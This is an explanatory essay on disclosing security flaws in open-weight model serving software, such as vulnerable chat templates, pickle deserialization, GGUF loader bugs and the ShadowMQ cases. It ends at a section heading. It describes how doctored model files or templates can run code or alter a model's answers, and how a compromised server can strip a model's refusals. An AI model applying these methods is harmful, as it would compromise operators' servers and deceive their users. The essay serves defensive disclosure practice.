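# Disclosing safety flaws in open-weight AI models and the software that serves them

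## What serves an open-weight model, and how disclosure normally works

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Examples include DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 and Qwen3. The weights are a large file of numbers, and other software has to load them, feed them text and turn the results back into words. The software between the weights and the user is called the serving stack. Like all software, it has bugs, and some of them let an outsider take over the machine or read what other people have typed.

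Disclosure means telling others about such a mistake, which involves deciding whom to tell, in what order, and when to tell the public. In the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, whoever discovered the problem (the finder) reports it privately first and publishes it later, by agreement or at a deadline. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that software security has about 30 years of experience with this. Their definition includes a software vendor who receives the report and repairs the product, but an open-weight model on somebody's own server has no single vendor to do this.

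### One request through the stack

The usual motives for running an open-weight model on one's own server are privacy, cost and legal rules, according to *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* by Tokarev and Itach (2026), who work at the security company Cyera. A law firm, for example, might do so because client documents may not leave the building. An employee types a question into a chat window and presses enter.

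The chat window belongs to a wrapper, an application such as LM Studio or Ollama that packages a more basic program to make it easy to use. Larger installations often add other software at this level, such as LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards each request to the right model, and LMCache, an add-on that stores intermediate results so the server doesn't have to compute them twice. Each has its own maintainers, the people who review and release changes to an open-source project.

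Next, a chat template, which is a small program that ships with the model, turns the conversation into a single string of text. It inserts markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The markers have to be arranged as they were in the model's training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two chat models built from the same Mistral-7B base that need different markers and would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. A tokenizer then converts the text into numbers.

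The model's developer supplies the weights, tokenizer and template, and is in principle responsible for all three, but in practice other people also write templates. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* is a community-made replacement for the official templates of Alibaba's Qwen models. It works in LM Studio, llama.cpp, vLLM and several other programs, and has reached version 22.3. An operator who installs it no longer runs Alibaba's template, so a later correction from Alibaba will not affect that server until someone merges it.

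The numbers now go to the inference engine, the program that does the computing. It passes them through the model's layers, obtains a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one and repeats. vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's Triton are common on servers. llama.cpp is the most common engine on personal machines. Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All are built on it, as are hundreds of smaller projects, according to Tokarev and Itach. The developers of these products did not write llama.cpp, but their products include its flaws, and users get a fix only when the developers of the product they use release a version with the corrected engine.

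Engines depend in turn on general-purpose libraries, which can make it hard to tell who is responsible for a flaw. *PYSEC 2026 567*, an entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes a service that vLLM used to pass data between machines. The vLLM team meant the service to be reachable only over a private network, at an address set by the operator. But PyTorch, the library the service relied on, by default ignored that address and accepted connections on every network the machine was attached to. According to the entry, an attacker who sent malicious data to the service could take control of the server. vLLM's developers, PyTorch's developers and an operator using a firewall could each have prevented this.

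The engine must first load the model's weights from a file, and the file format has had security problems of its own. The older format, pickle, is Python's general way of saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run any code its author put there, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. Hugging Face, the company behind the largest site for sharing models, designed safetensors to prevent this by storing only a header of at most 100 megabytes, followed by raw numbers. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the format's trademark and code repository and governs the project, though two Hugging Face engineers still lead the work.

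llama.cpp reads a third format, GGUF, whose header states how large each block of numbers is. The engine uses those figures to decide how much memory to set aside and how far to read, so a false header does damage if the engine fails to check it. Ollama's loader failed to check in exactly this way. In the flaw with the number CVE-2026-7482, the loader accepted files that declared more data than they held and read on into neighbouring memory. That memory could hold prompts, messages and secret keys, on roughly 300,000 deployments, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft*. A format that cannot run code is therefore only half of the protection, and the other half is up to whoever writes the loader.

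The law firm probably got its file from a model hub, and hubs differ a good deal in how much they check. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Hugging Face scans every upload for malware, inspects pickle files and runs scanners from two outside companies, while PyTorch Hub does no automated scanning. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) found that even the thorough scanners treat a chat template inside a GGUF file as trusted configuration, and copies of GGUF files carry no signature tying them to their source.

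The file is quite likely not the developer's own. Within days of a major release, other people publish quantized copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines. These copies, like fine-tuned and merged versions, are derivative models, and the developer cannot edit them. If the original contained a bad template, every copy made before the correction still contains it until the copy's maker replaces the file.

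The last party is the operator, here the law firm, which chooses the versions, the network and who may log in. The developers of vLLM and llama.cpp leave much of the security to the operator. vLLM's *Security* page warns that all traffic between the machines of a multi-machine installation is insecure by default and that operators must isolate it. In llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, the maintainers exclude whole kinds of problems, such as untrusted models and the separation of several customers on one machine, and they send reports about third-party code in their repository to the projects it came from. Sometimes only the operator will act. When a flaw was found in an old version of vLLM's core that was already off by default, the team decided that the fix was too invasive to make and told users to secure their networks, according to OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2017*.

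In March 2026, Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, wrote that a long chain of fragile components "developed by different parties" lies between typing a task and getting a result, which makes it difficult to "consolidate the entire stack". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the remark on his weblog. Gerganov was explaining why local models often work badly with coding tools, not discussing security, but a party that cannot fix quality bugs across the whole chain has the same problem with security bugs.

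### The same flaw behind a company's interface

By contrast, when people can reach a model only through its owner's website or programming interface, the owner can protect everybody within a day if the repair is simple. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) summarises an attack that the firm Parameter Labs found on ChatGPT. A link to a shared page could expose the private data of any signed-in user who opened it, or let an attacker act in that user's name. The attack relied on third-party components, including a library for typing mathematics and a YouTube address from which OpenAI's page accepted scripts. OpenAI closed the hole anyway, without users having to install anything, and paid the finders $5,000.

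This convenience has drawbacks for outsiders. Cattell and colleagues observe that users of hosted models usually cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once it has been fixed. When weights and code are open, the old version stays available permanently. Researchers can use it to check that the flaw was real and that the repair works, but attackers can also study it to find ways into servers that nobody has updated.

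### Why a flaw in the runtime is a safety matter

Flaws in serving software are a matter of AI safety as well as ordinary computer security, because a model's behaviour depends on the machine it runs on. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, describes a set of vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker with no password take over a server running Triton. The attacker could then have stolen the models, intercepted the data passing through, altered the models' answers, and moved on to other machines in the organisation.

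Stealing a model that anyone can download matters little, unless the operator has trained it further on private material. The greater concern is that whoever controls the server can alter the model's answers. They can swap the weights for a version without the original's refusals, rewrite the template, or switch off the operator's filters, and the employee at the law firm would still see the same chat window. The developer's safety tests covered the model as released, so they don't show what such a server will send back.

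Anyone can already strip the safeguards from their own copy of an open-weight model, but doing so affects only themselves and the people they choose to serve. By exploiting a runtime flaw, an attacker can reach someone else's users, who have no reason to be on guard.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

People who report problems in AI systems come from several professions and use terms with overlapping meanings. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, collects definitions of four of these terms. The table paraphrases the definitions and applies each to the Ollama flaw.

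| Term | Meaning | In the Ollama case |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The loader does not compare a file's declared size with its real length |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident; the security profession's term, for threats to software | An outsider can use the missing check to read the server's memory |
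| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; the safety engineer's term | A server with the old loader holds secret keys and accepts files from strangers |
| Incident | A real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation | Somebody reads a user's messages or keys in this way |

"Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms. The definitions of "hazard" and "vulnerability" are nearly identical, and differ mainly in who uses the word. In practice, the difference is whether someone with bad intent could make use of the flaw, which is a question on the FLARE-AI form. The CVE system, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, has a narrower definition. As Cattell and colleagues quote it, a vulnerability comes from a weakness that somebody can exploit, with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that gives wrong drug doses in answer to honest questions has a hazardous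 flaw, but no attacker is involved, so the flaw has no obvious place in the catalogue. Finders and maintainers often disagree about borderline cases.

### Coordinated disclosure with one vendor

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between people who find flaws and the makers of affected products, has written much of the standard guidance on disclosure. It describes coordinated disclosure as a way to reduce the adversary's advantage while someone is still dealing with the vulnerability. The same knowledge helps attackers and defenders, so defenders should get it first. In outline, CERT/CC's process starts with discovery, followed by a report, a check that the report is accurate, a repair, and then public awareness.

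The Triton case followed that outline closely. Wiz found that an error message contained the name of a private area of the server's memory, and that a feature open to every user accepted this name without checking whose memory it was. Wiz reported the problem privately to Nvidia on 15 May 2025, and Nvidia acknowledged the report the next day. The public heard nothing while Nvidia prepared the fix, until 4 August, 81 days after the report. That day Nvidia released the fix with a security bulletin and three CVE numbers, and Wiz published its own account, leaving out the last steps of the attack.

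The bulletin is an advisory, a public notice of what is affected and how to fix or contain it. In this case, users had to upgrade both Triton and its Python component to version 25.07. Each CVE number identifies one vulnerability, so that scanners, newspapers and system administrators can all refer to it unambiguously. The MITRE Corporation manages the system and settles disputes, while outside organisations called numbering authorities assign numbers, each within a defined scope. The United States' National Vulnerability Database then adds a standard product name, the type of weakness and a severity score, so an organisation can quickly find out whether it runs anything affected.

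Open-source projects can work the same way. Under vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* procedure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately through the code-hosting site GitHub. A small named team assesses the report, develops a fix with the maintainers, and drafts the advisory with the finder's help. The project then releases the fix and publishes the advisory. It tries to minimize the time between the first public hint of the problem and the fixed version becoming available to users.

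The Triton case was easy because Nvidia wrote the faulty code, released the product, assigned the CVE numbers and had an audience for its bulletin. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* reduces the finder's task to two questions that recur at every stage: what to do with the knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when. For Wiz, the answer to the second was Nvidia first, then everyone. For a flaw in llama.cpp, the makers of hundreds of products that use it also have a case for being told after the maintainers but before the public.

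### Publishing at once, or never

Some finders skip the private stage and publish everything immediately, often with working attack code. They do this so that users know how exposed they are, can defend themselves and can press the vendor to act. Full details also let other researchers confirm the finding, which a notice that withholds them may not allow. Some open-source projects also choose to handle security problems in public so that more people review the fix. But publishing a flaw before a fix is available can give attackers an advantage over users until the fix reaches them, which can take a long time when it has to pass from engine to wrapper to operator.

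The opposite course is to tell nobody. Vendors may want to protect trade secrets or avoid bad press, and some finders hope that criminals won't discover a vulnerability if nobody mentions it. CERT/CC notes that data on how well this works are hard to get, because the cases are hidden by definition. Secrecy seems unlikely to work for open-source engines, because anyone can read the code and find the same mistake.

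There are options in between. One is for the vendor to warn only its own customers, but this is rarely practical for open-source software, and nobody has a list of the people who downloaded a Qwen model. Another is for the finder to publish enough for users to protect themselves but hold back the details of the attack, as Wiz did.

CERT/CC prefers coordinated disclosure, though it says there is no optimal formula for minimising harm. It avoids the older name, "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* says that "responsible" is vague and draws attention to who is behaving well or badly instead of to fixing the problem.

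## Deciding what kind of flaw it is and who can fix it

When a flaw involves an open-weight model, a finder can ask what smallest change would remove it, who can ship that change, and who else has to act before users are safe. These questions are more useful than asking whose fault the flaw is, which tends to have several answers. They sort flaws into three kinds. A runtime flaw is a mistake in the serving software that causes trouble whatever model the software runs. A file-handling flaw lets something harmful that someone has put in a model file act on the machine when the serving software handles the file. A behaviour flaw is in the answers the model gives.

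The finder can usually identify the kind of flaw by swapping parts. If the problem remains when they load a model file from a source they trust, it is a runtime flaw. If the machine is at risk only when it opens a doctored file, it is a file-handling flaw. If the same weights give the same bad answers in a different engine, it is a behaviour flaw, provided the finder used the correct chat template.

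| Kind | Smallest change | Who can ship it | Who else must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime flaw | A correction to the faulty code | The maintainers of the engine, library or wrapper | Makers of products that include the code, and operators, who have to update |
| File-handling flaw | A check or restriction in the program that reads the file | The maintainers of that program | The same people, and hubs, which can take down files known to be harmful |
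| Behaviour flaw | New weights, or a filter around the model | The developer for weights, each operator for a filter | Makers of derivative models, and operators |

Deciding who can fix a flaw in open-source software means finding who can release a change, since almost anyone can write one. For example, llama.cpp's server has an option to unload the model after a quiet period. Tokarev and Itach found that the server could free the model's memory while still handling a request, which then kept using the freed memory. This can happen with any model, so it is a runtime flaw. They published patches, but most users will get a fix only if llama.cpp's maintainers release one. Until then, operators can leave the option off.

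### Chat templates that could run code

File-handling flaws cause the most argument, and chat templates are the best-documented example. Most templates use Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions that Python programs use to assemble text. Jinja's ordinary mode is meant for templates the programmer wrote, and it lets them reach into Python and from there into the operating system. Its sandboxed mode blocks that access. If an engine processes a template from a downloaded file in the ordinary mode, whoever wrote the template can run code on the machine.

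llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, did this for a while. According to OSV's *llama-cpp-python vulnerable to Remote Code Execution by Server-Side Template Injection* (2024), it read the template from the GGUF file and compared it with the formats it knew. If it recognised none of them, it used the file's own template without a sandbox. Whoever had written the file could then run code on the machine of anyone who loaded the model and started a chat. The flaw, CVE-2024-34359, affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71, and version 0.2.72 removed it.

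Nearly two years later, the same mistake appeared in SGLang, in the part of the server that ranks documents by relevance to a query. CERT/CC published the flaw as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. An attacker puts a harmful template in a GGUF file, an operator downloads and loads the file, and the attacker's code runs when a request reaches the ranking function. CERT/CC had received no reply from the project's maintainers, but it recommended that SGLang switch to Jinja's sandbox. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, the project merged that change on 29 April and included it in version 0.5.11.

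Everyone involved had some reason to call the flaw another party's problem. The original model's developer wrote a harmless template and cannot edit a copy that someone else has tampered with, while the person who tampered with it could edit it but does not want to.

A hub can answer that it only hosts files, and that a template is a legitimate part of a model. Hugging Face gave roughly this answer in a similar case involving templates that alter a model's answers but do not run code. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, Fogel (2025) describes reporting to Hugging Face in June 2025 that its website displayed only the template of the first GGUF file in a collection, so a clean template could hide a harmful one in the next file. Hugging Face replied a week later that this was a display issue and not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which Fogel also contacted, replied that users are responsible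 for choosing models they trust.

The engine's maintainers, finally, can say that the operator chose to run an untrusted model. Several projects have this position in writing.

I think the engine's excuse is the weakest of these, which is why CERT/CC's recommendation seems right.

A template only needs to arrange text, which doesn't require access to the operating system, so the engine can block that access without losing anything useful. One change to the engine also covers every model file, including those not yet uploaded. A hub that deletes a harmful file removes only that file, not the copies people have already downloaded. Operators can isolate their servers, but each would have to do it.

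The people who assign CVE numbers use a similar test. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns numbers for software in the Erlang family of programming languages, asks in its checklist whether a change in the affected product itself can fix the issue. Both template flaws meet that test. Under the CVE rules quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules*, products share a single number if they are vulnerable because they share code. llama-cpp-python and SGLang each contained the flaw in their own code, so they have separate numbers, and the 2024 fix to llama-cpp-python did not fix SGLang.

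The same dispute appears in the severity scores. The llama-cpp-python flaw scored 9.6 out of 10, with a note that the attack requires some user action. In the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the SGLang flaw 9.8 and recorded that no user action is required. In both cases, the operator has to load the attacker's file. The scorers apparently disagreed about whether loading a model counts as a user action or as part of the software's normal operation.

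### The vLLM flaw is a different kind

The Hacker News reported that vLLM had fixed "the same attack surface" in late 2025, as CVE-2025-61620, but this is true only in the loose sense that both flaws involve Jinja templates. According to OSV's *vLLM*, the server let clients send their own template with a request, and a client could write one whose loops used so much processor time and memory that the server stopped responding to other users. The advisory describes no way to run code or read data. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* rates the flaw as moderate, at 6.5, partly because the attacker needs a login or some other way to supply templates.

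The vLLM attack doesn't require a doctored model file, so it exploits a runtime flaw. Operators who load only models from developers they trust are safe from the SGLang attack, and those who serve only trusted colleagues are safe from the vLLM one, but neither precaution protects against both.

Classifying the flaw correctly also matters for the repair. A finder who had treated this one as the known template problem would probably have recommended the wrong change. Red Hat lists missing sandboxing among the causes, but a sandbox mainly limits what a template can access, and nested loops inside it can still run for a very long time. It also wasn't enough for vLLM to forbid the setting through which clients sent templates, because a second setting could overwrite the first. Version 0.11.0 contains the fix.

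### Where projects draw the line

After sorting the flaw, the finder has to check whether the project counts it as a vulnerability. On 11 January 2026, llama.cpp's maintainers merged a change to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". Under the earlier policy, people could privately report any vulnerability except those arising from uses the maintainers had warned against, such as running untrusted models outside a sandbox. The new policy keeps those exceptions and covers only the core library, the computing library beneath it, the Python package for GGUF files, and the server. Within the server, the maintainers exclude the web interface, experimental features, features they don't recommend for untrusted environments, and bugs that only let someone crash or stall the server. They would therefore not have counted the vLLM flaw as a vulnerability.

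A report must also include a working demonstration, and the maintainers refuse reports written entirely by AI. They ask people to file everything outside the list as an ordinary GitHub issue, which is public. If a dangerous flaw falls outside the list, a finder who follows these instructions will reveal it before anyone has written a fix.

The maintainers discussed their reasons in a second llama.cpp change merged the same day. One of them, ngxson, was planning features that connect the server to outside tools through a protocol called MCP. The features were for people running the program on their own machine, and ngxson wanted to keep problems with them from being reported as vulnerabilities. In ngxson's view, the security programme should cover only servers on a public network.

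This fits badly with the rest of the policy, which excludes anything covered by its warnings. llama.cpp's creator had added a warning not to use the server on untrusted networks (Gerganov, 2025, *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*), so the policy, read literally, rules out the case that ngxson wanted to keep. In practice the maintainers have been more generous than the policy's text. In 2025 they fixed an error in the GGUF reader that could make the program read and write outside its memory (OSV, 2025, *Integer Overflow in GGUF Parser can lead to Heap Out-of-Bounds Read/Write*). Gerganov's warning also covers the RPC backend, which spreads work over several machines, yet the project patched a flaw in that backend that let outsiders run code (Red Hat, 2026).

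PyTorch's maintainers apply a broader principle, writing in their security policy that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. On this view, a model file that takes over the computer is no more a flaw in PyTorch than a malicious script is a flaw in Python. An advisory about PyTorch's tools for communication between machines, listed in GitLab's *PyTorch*, was later withdrawn because it "describes known functionality".

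But the same policy calls a restricted way of loading files, the setting `weights_only=True`, secure "to our knowledge". In the report reproduced in OSV's *PyTorch*, a finder quoted PyTorch's documentation on the setting and then showed that a file could still run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes another way past the setting, with a severity of 8.8. Both flaws received advisories. The same harm from the same type of file can be a vulnerability or expected behaviour, depending on what the project promised. Before arguing about scope, a finder should check whether the flaw breaks a promise in the documentation.

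OpenAI (2025), which is a numbering authority for its own products, assigns CVE numbers to exploitable flaws in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. It excludes model behaviour, such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), and directs people to separate channels for these. The exclusion matters little to users of a hosted model, because they have nothing to install. Users of an open-weight model would have to download new weights to benefit from a correction, and CVE numbers are useful for flaws that require users to act. If a developer of open weights copied OpenAI's rule, those users would have no CVE number for the flaw.

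### What AI vendors accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied such rules across the industry. They took 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and looked for a disclosure policy on each vendor's website, on bug bounty platforms and in the standard contact files that websites publish. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%), and only 48 vendors mentioned AI-related flaws. They divided the relevant text from these 48 into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check the labels, two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages, with an agreement score of 0.816, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also traced 205 changes to the policies through archived copies and change logs.

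Here is how often the policies put some of the main types in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a proprietary model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions in the model's input (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

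The most common reasons vendors gave for exclusions were that the problems had no demonstrable security impact (eight vendors) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five said such problems are hard to reproduce, and two said they cannot patch them.

Piao and colleagues also sorted all 264 vendors by their general approach. They counted 46 as proactive, meaning the vendors explain how to report AI flaws, and 115 as silent on the subject. The remaining 103 either reject reports of AI flaws or have no reporting channel at all.

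When a policy defined a flaw by its result, such as access to another customer's data, the vendor accepted it 91% of the time. This suggests that someone reporting a template flaw should first state that an outsider can run code on the server, then explain that the code arrives in a model file.

The numbers are small, and the finding on jailbreaking rests on only eleven mentions. The sample also covers only companies with commercial products, so it's a poor guide to volunteer projects like llama.cpp. Still, the researchers compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving these vendors, and most of the incidents concerned harmful content, the area where the policies are least likely to accept reports. Some of that mismatch may come from the incident database, which relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, who are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than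 a hidden security breach.

### Narrow scope or broad scope

The main argument for a narrow scope is that it saves maintainers' time. llama.cpp's maintainers describe themselves as volunteers working on a reasonable-effort basis, and each private report takes time they could spend fixing something else. A closed list lets them turn away a report about an experimental feature without a long argument. This approach has respectable precedents outside AI. The maintainers of LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building software, state that many of their tools are not hardened against malicious input. They welcome reports of crashes in those tools, but as ordinary bugs.

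LLVM's users, however, mostly give it code they wrote or chose with some care. People who run local models routinely download files from strangers, and many rely on the software's defaults. Tokarev and Itach note that llama.cpp's server requires no password by default and that people typically set it to accept connections from any network. LM Studio says users should review their models, but this is hard to do because, according to Fogel, the application loads templates automatically and its model browser doesn't display them.

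Security labels make this worse. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports six previously unknown flaws that let a file run code, all in loading methods that their makers promoted as secure. Two of the resulting CVE records were the first for the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine-learning library. The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that security labels strongly affect how safe people feel. A short list of past vulnerabilities may only mean that few people had looked for them, or that projects had declined to count the flaws people found.

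When several parties each define their scope narrowly, all of them can turn away a report of a file-handling flaw without breaking their own rules. The developers of LLMKube, a small tool for running models on clusters of machines, send reports about llama.cpp to llama.cpp and reports about models to the models' providers. This is sensible, because LLMKube's developers can fix neither. But llama.cpp's maintainers can answer that the trouble came from an untrusted model, and the provider can answer that somebody else altered the file.

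Tokarev and Itach began reporting flaws to llama.cpp in July 2025, and the maintainers closed several of the reports without a fix. VulnCheck, an outside numbering authority, eventually gave ten of the flaws CVE numbers, and five of those were still unpatched on 1 June 2026. The January policy can't fully explain the closures, because the maintainers had closed the earliest report six days before they adopted it. But the case suggests that closing a report saves less trouble than it seems to, since the flaws became public anyway and users had to find out for themselves which ones still applied.

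On balance, a narrow scope is reasonable for features that are off by default and that few people expose to strangers. It is much harder to defend for flaws in how programs read model files, because most people use these programs to open files from the internet. A project short of reviewers could also give a doubtful report low priority and still let the finder send it privately. llama.cpp's policy ties these two decisions together.

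## Finding the other projects that share the flaw

A finder usually discovers a flaw in one project, but others may share it. Fixing the first project does not fix the others, and it can leave their users worse off because a public fix in open-source code shows attackers what the mistake was. The finder therefore needs to identify the other affected projects, preferably before the first fix comes out.

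A flaw can reach many projects when developers copy code, use the same library or engine, or build new models from a vulnerable one, and each route requires a different search.

### ShadowMQ and copied code

In 2024 the security company Oligo examined Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack's default inference server passed data between processes with the messaging library ZeroMQ, through the Python package pyzmq. One pyzmq function receives a message and immediately opens it with pickle, which can run code hidden in the message. Llama Stack used this function on a network connection that required no password, so anyone who could reach the connection could take over the server.

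According to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, the company reported the flaw to Meta on 29 September 2024, and Meta released a fix on 10 October. The fix replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data. pyzmq's maintainer agreed that the function was unsafe with untrusted data but pointed out that Meta had chosen to use it on an open connection. The pyzmq project added a warning to its documentation.

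Oligo then found nearly the same mistake in five other inference servers. It published the whole story in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

| Project | Response | When |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Left the old engine unfixed, since a newer, unaffected one was already the default | May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that each message comes from someone holding a secret key | May 2025 |
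| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Acknowledged the problem but made incomplete fixes | Still incomplete in November 2025 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No patch | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

Oligo Security lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, the maintainers "decided not to fix this issue". The project's advisory (vLLM (2025)) lists 0.10.0 as the patched version but also includes the original statement that there would be no fix. An operator still running the old engine in November 2025 could easily have concluded from Oligo's timeline that an update in May had made their server safe.

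Modular fixed its server in June, but the CVE record only appeared on 18 November (MITRE (2025)), so for about five months its users could not find the flaw with a scanner that relied on CVE records.

### How to search for copies

The evidence of copying is strong for SGLang and Modular. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo offers no such evidence that vLLM or TensorRT-LLM took the code from Meta. The Llama Stack flaw, which The Hacker News called the root cause, may only have been the first one Oligo noticed. The earliest vLLM version covered by its advisory, 0.5.2, came out in July 2024, the same month Meta introduced Llama Stack. The two teams may well have made the mistake independently, since pickle is the easiest way to send a Python object from one process to another.

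A finder can search public code for distinctive lines from the faulty file, including its comments and unusual names. Notes such as "adapted from" are especially useful, and the finder should follow them to both the project the code came from and any projects that reused it. Following these notes would have connected SGLang to vLLM, but someone who searched only for copies of Meta's file could have missed both projects.

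The finder also has to search for the mistake itself, however it is written, which here means any place where data from the network reaches pickle or a similar tool. Searching only for the pyzmq function wouldn't have been enough, because vLLM's code received the message in one line and passed it to pickle in another. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites two research tools for finding copied vulnerabilities, HiddenCPG and VGraph. Such tools turn a program into a graph of its structure and of how data moves through it, so a copy can still match even if its variables have been renamed.

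These methods produce candidates, and the finder still has to check whether an attacker can reach the faulty code in each one. In vLLM, the faulty code ran on secondary machines that connected to a primary one, so an attacker first had to take over the primary or redirect traffic inside the network. Modular's server was vulnerable only with an experimental option switched on, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail*. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. But many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so that figure doesn't measure how many servers are vulnerable.

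### The same repository, again

A finder should also search the rest of the project where they found the flaw, as SGLang's later history shows. In February 2026 a researcher at Orca Security found the same unsafe use of pickle in two more parts of SGLang, which different teams maintained. One part generated images and other media, and the other split work between machines. The code base contained more than 20 calls to pickle and similar functions. CERT/CC published the flaws on 12 March and later named version 0.5.10 as the fix.

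Another followed on 18 May, described in CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). It was in the media module's scheduler, the component that hands out work. Orca had noticed pickle in the code that talks to the scheduler, but gave it lower priority because it connected only to "internal scheduler endpoints". But the scheduler accepted connections from any network by default. A finder should check how the program behaves before ruling out a candidate because it seems internal.

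Nvidia also had to deal with unsafe deserialization (turning received data back into objects) in another part of TensorRT-LLM, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) records.

### What a search in October 2024 would have changed

Oligo seems to have searched for other affected projects early. In its article on Llama Stack, it already reported that several AI frameworks used pyzmq unsafely and said more findings would follow. Seven months passed between Meta's fix and the responses from vLLM and Nvidia, but those projects may have needed part of that time for their own work, since Oligo's later timeline doesn't show when it told them.

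The official CVE entry of 23 October 2024 (GCVE (2024)) described the use of pickle for network messages but listed only Llama Stack as affected, so it did not warn other projects that they might have the same flaw. A developer at Nvidia would have had to read an entry about a Meta product and think to check their own code.

If Oligo had told the other projects in October 2024, vLLM would probably have benefited most. In May 2025 its maintainers said they were leaving the flaw because the affected engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and because few people ran vLLM across several machines in the affected way. Only the second reason would have applied in October 2024, when the engine was still the default, so the maintainers would have had a much stronger reason to repair it. TensorRT-LLM's users might have received a fix up to seven months sooner, since Nvidia's record lists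 every version before 0.18.2 as affected (GCVE (2025)). Modular might have copied code without the flaw, if it had not already copied the faulty version.

An early search would not have found every case. SGLang's developers added the media module that Orca examined on 5 November 2025, the same month that Oligo published ShadowMQ, so a search a year earlier would have missed it. Since projects keep adding code, the only lasting remedy is for them to stop using pickle on network data, for example by having an automatic test reject new uses.

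### llama.cpp and shared dependencies

When products share an engine, the search starts with a list of the products that include it. For example, the makers of Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All could check their products against the ten CVE records from Cyera's 2026 audit of llama.cpp. In that audit, Tokarev and Itach looked at llama.cpp's Android interface, web server and GGUF model file reader, where outside input reaches memory that llama.cpp manages by hand.

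A product that includes llama.cpp doesn't automatically have all ten flaws. Tokarev and Itach demonstrated attacks on llama.cpp's sample Android code and on its bundled server, not on Ollama or LM Studio. For each product, the finder has to check which version of llama.cpp it contains, whether it includes the faulty component, and whether its settings make the flaw reachable.

For example, the code behind the two flaws in the server's option to unload an idle model entered llama.cpp on 21 December 2025 and was still there on 1 June 2026. A product whose copy of the engine predates that code doesn't have the flaws, and one with a newer copy has them only if it uses llama.cpp's own server with that option switched on.

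Flaws in llama.cpp's core library can affect more products than flaws in its server. In one flaw, llama.cpp sets aside memory for a batch of input without checking the result of a multiplication. Any product that lets an outsider influence the numbers being multiplied could be at risk, whether or not it uses the server. Another flaw occurs when llama.cpp restores a saved session, which matters for products that accept session files from untrusted sources.

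Package registries and GitHub's dependency graph can show which projects declare that they use a library. They are less reliable for an engine written in C++, because developers often copy its source into their own repository or ship it compiled inside an application. The finder then has to look for the engine's source folders, and for its build number in the finished product. Operators face the same task, and Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, advises them to look for applications that include llama.cpp indirectly.

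llama.cpp's flaws have also spread by copying. Developers copied the project's official Android sample into dozens of other projects. The maintainers replaced the sample in December 2025, and when Tokarev and Itach sent in advisories about it on 7 January 2026, the maintainers closed them the same day, in light of the rewrite. But the rewrite did nothing for apps that still contained the old sample, and updating the engine alone wouldn't remove it from them. To find those apps, someone has to search for the text of the sample.

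A dependency list can be useful even when the library is not at fault. A list of inference servers that used pyzmq would have been a good starting point for the ShadowMQ search, although the mistake was in how the servers used the library.

### Descent from a vulnerable model

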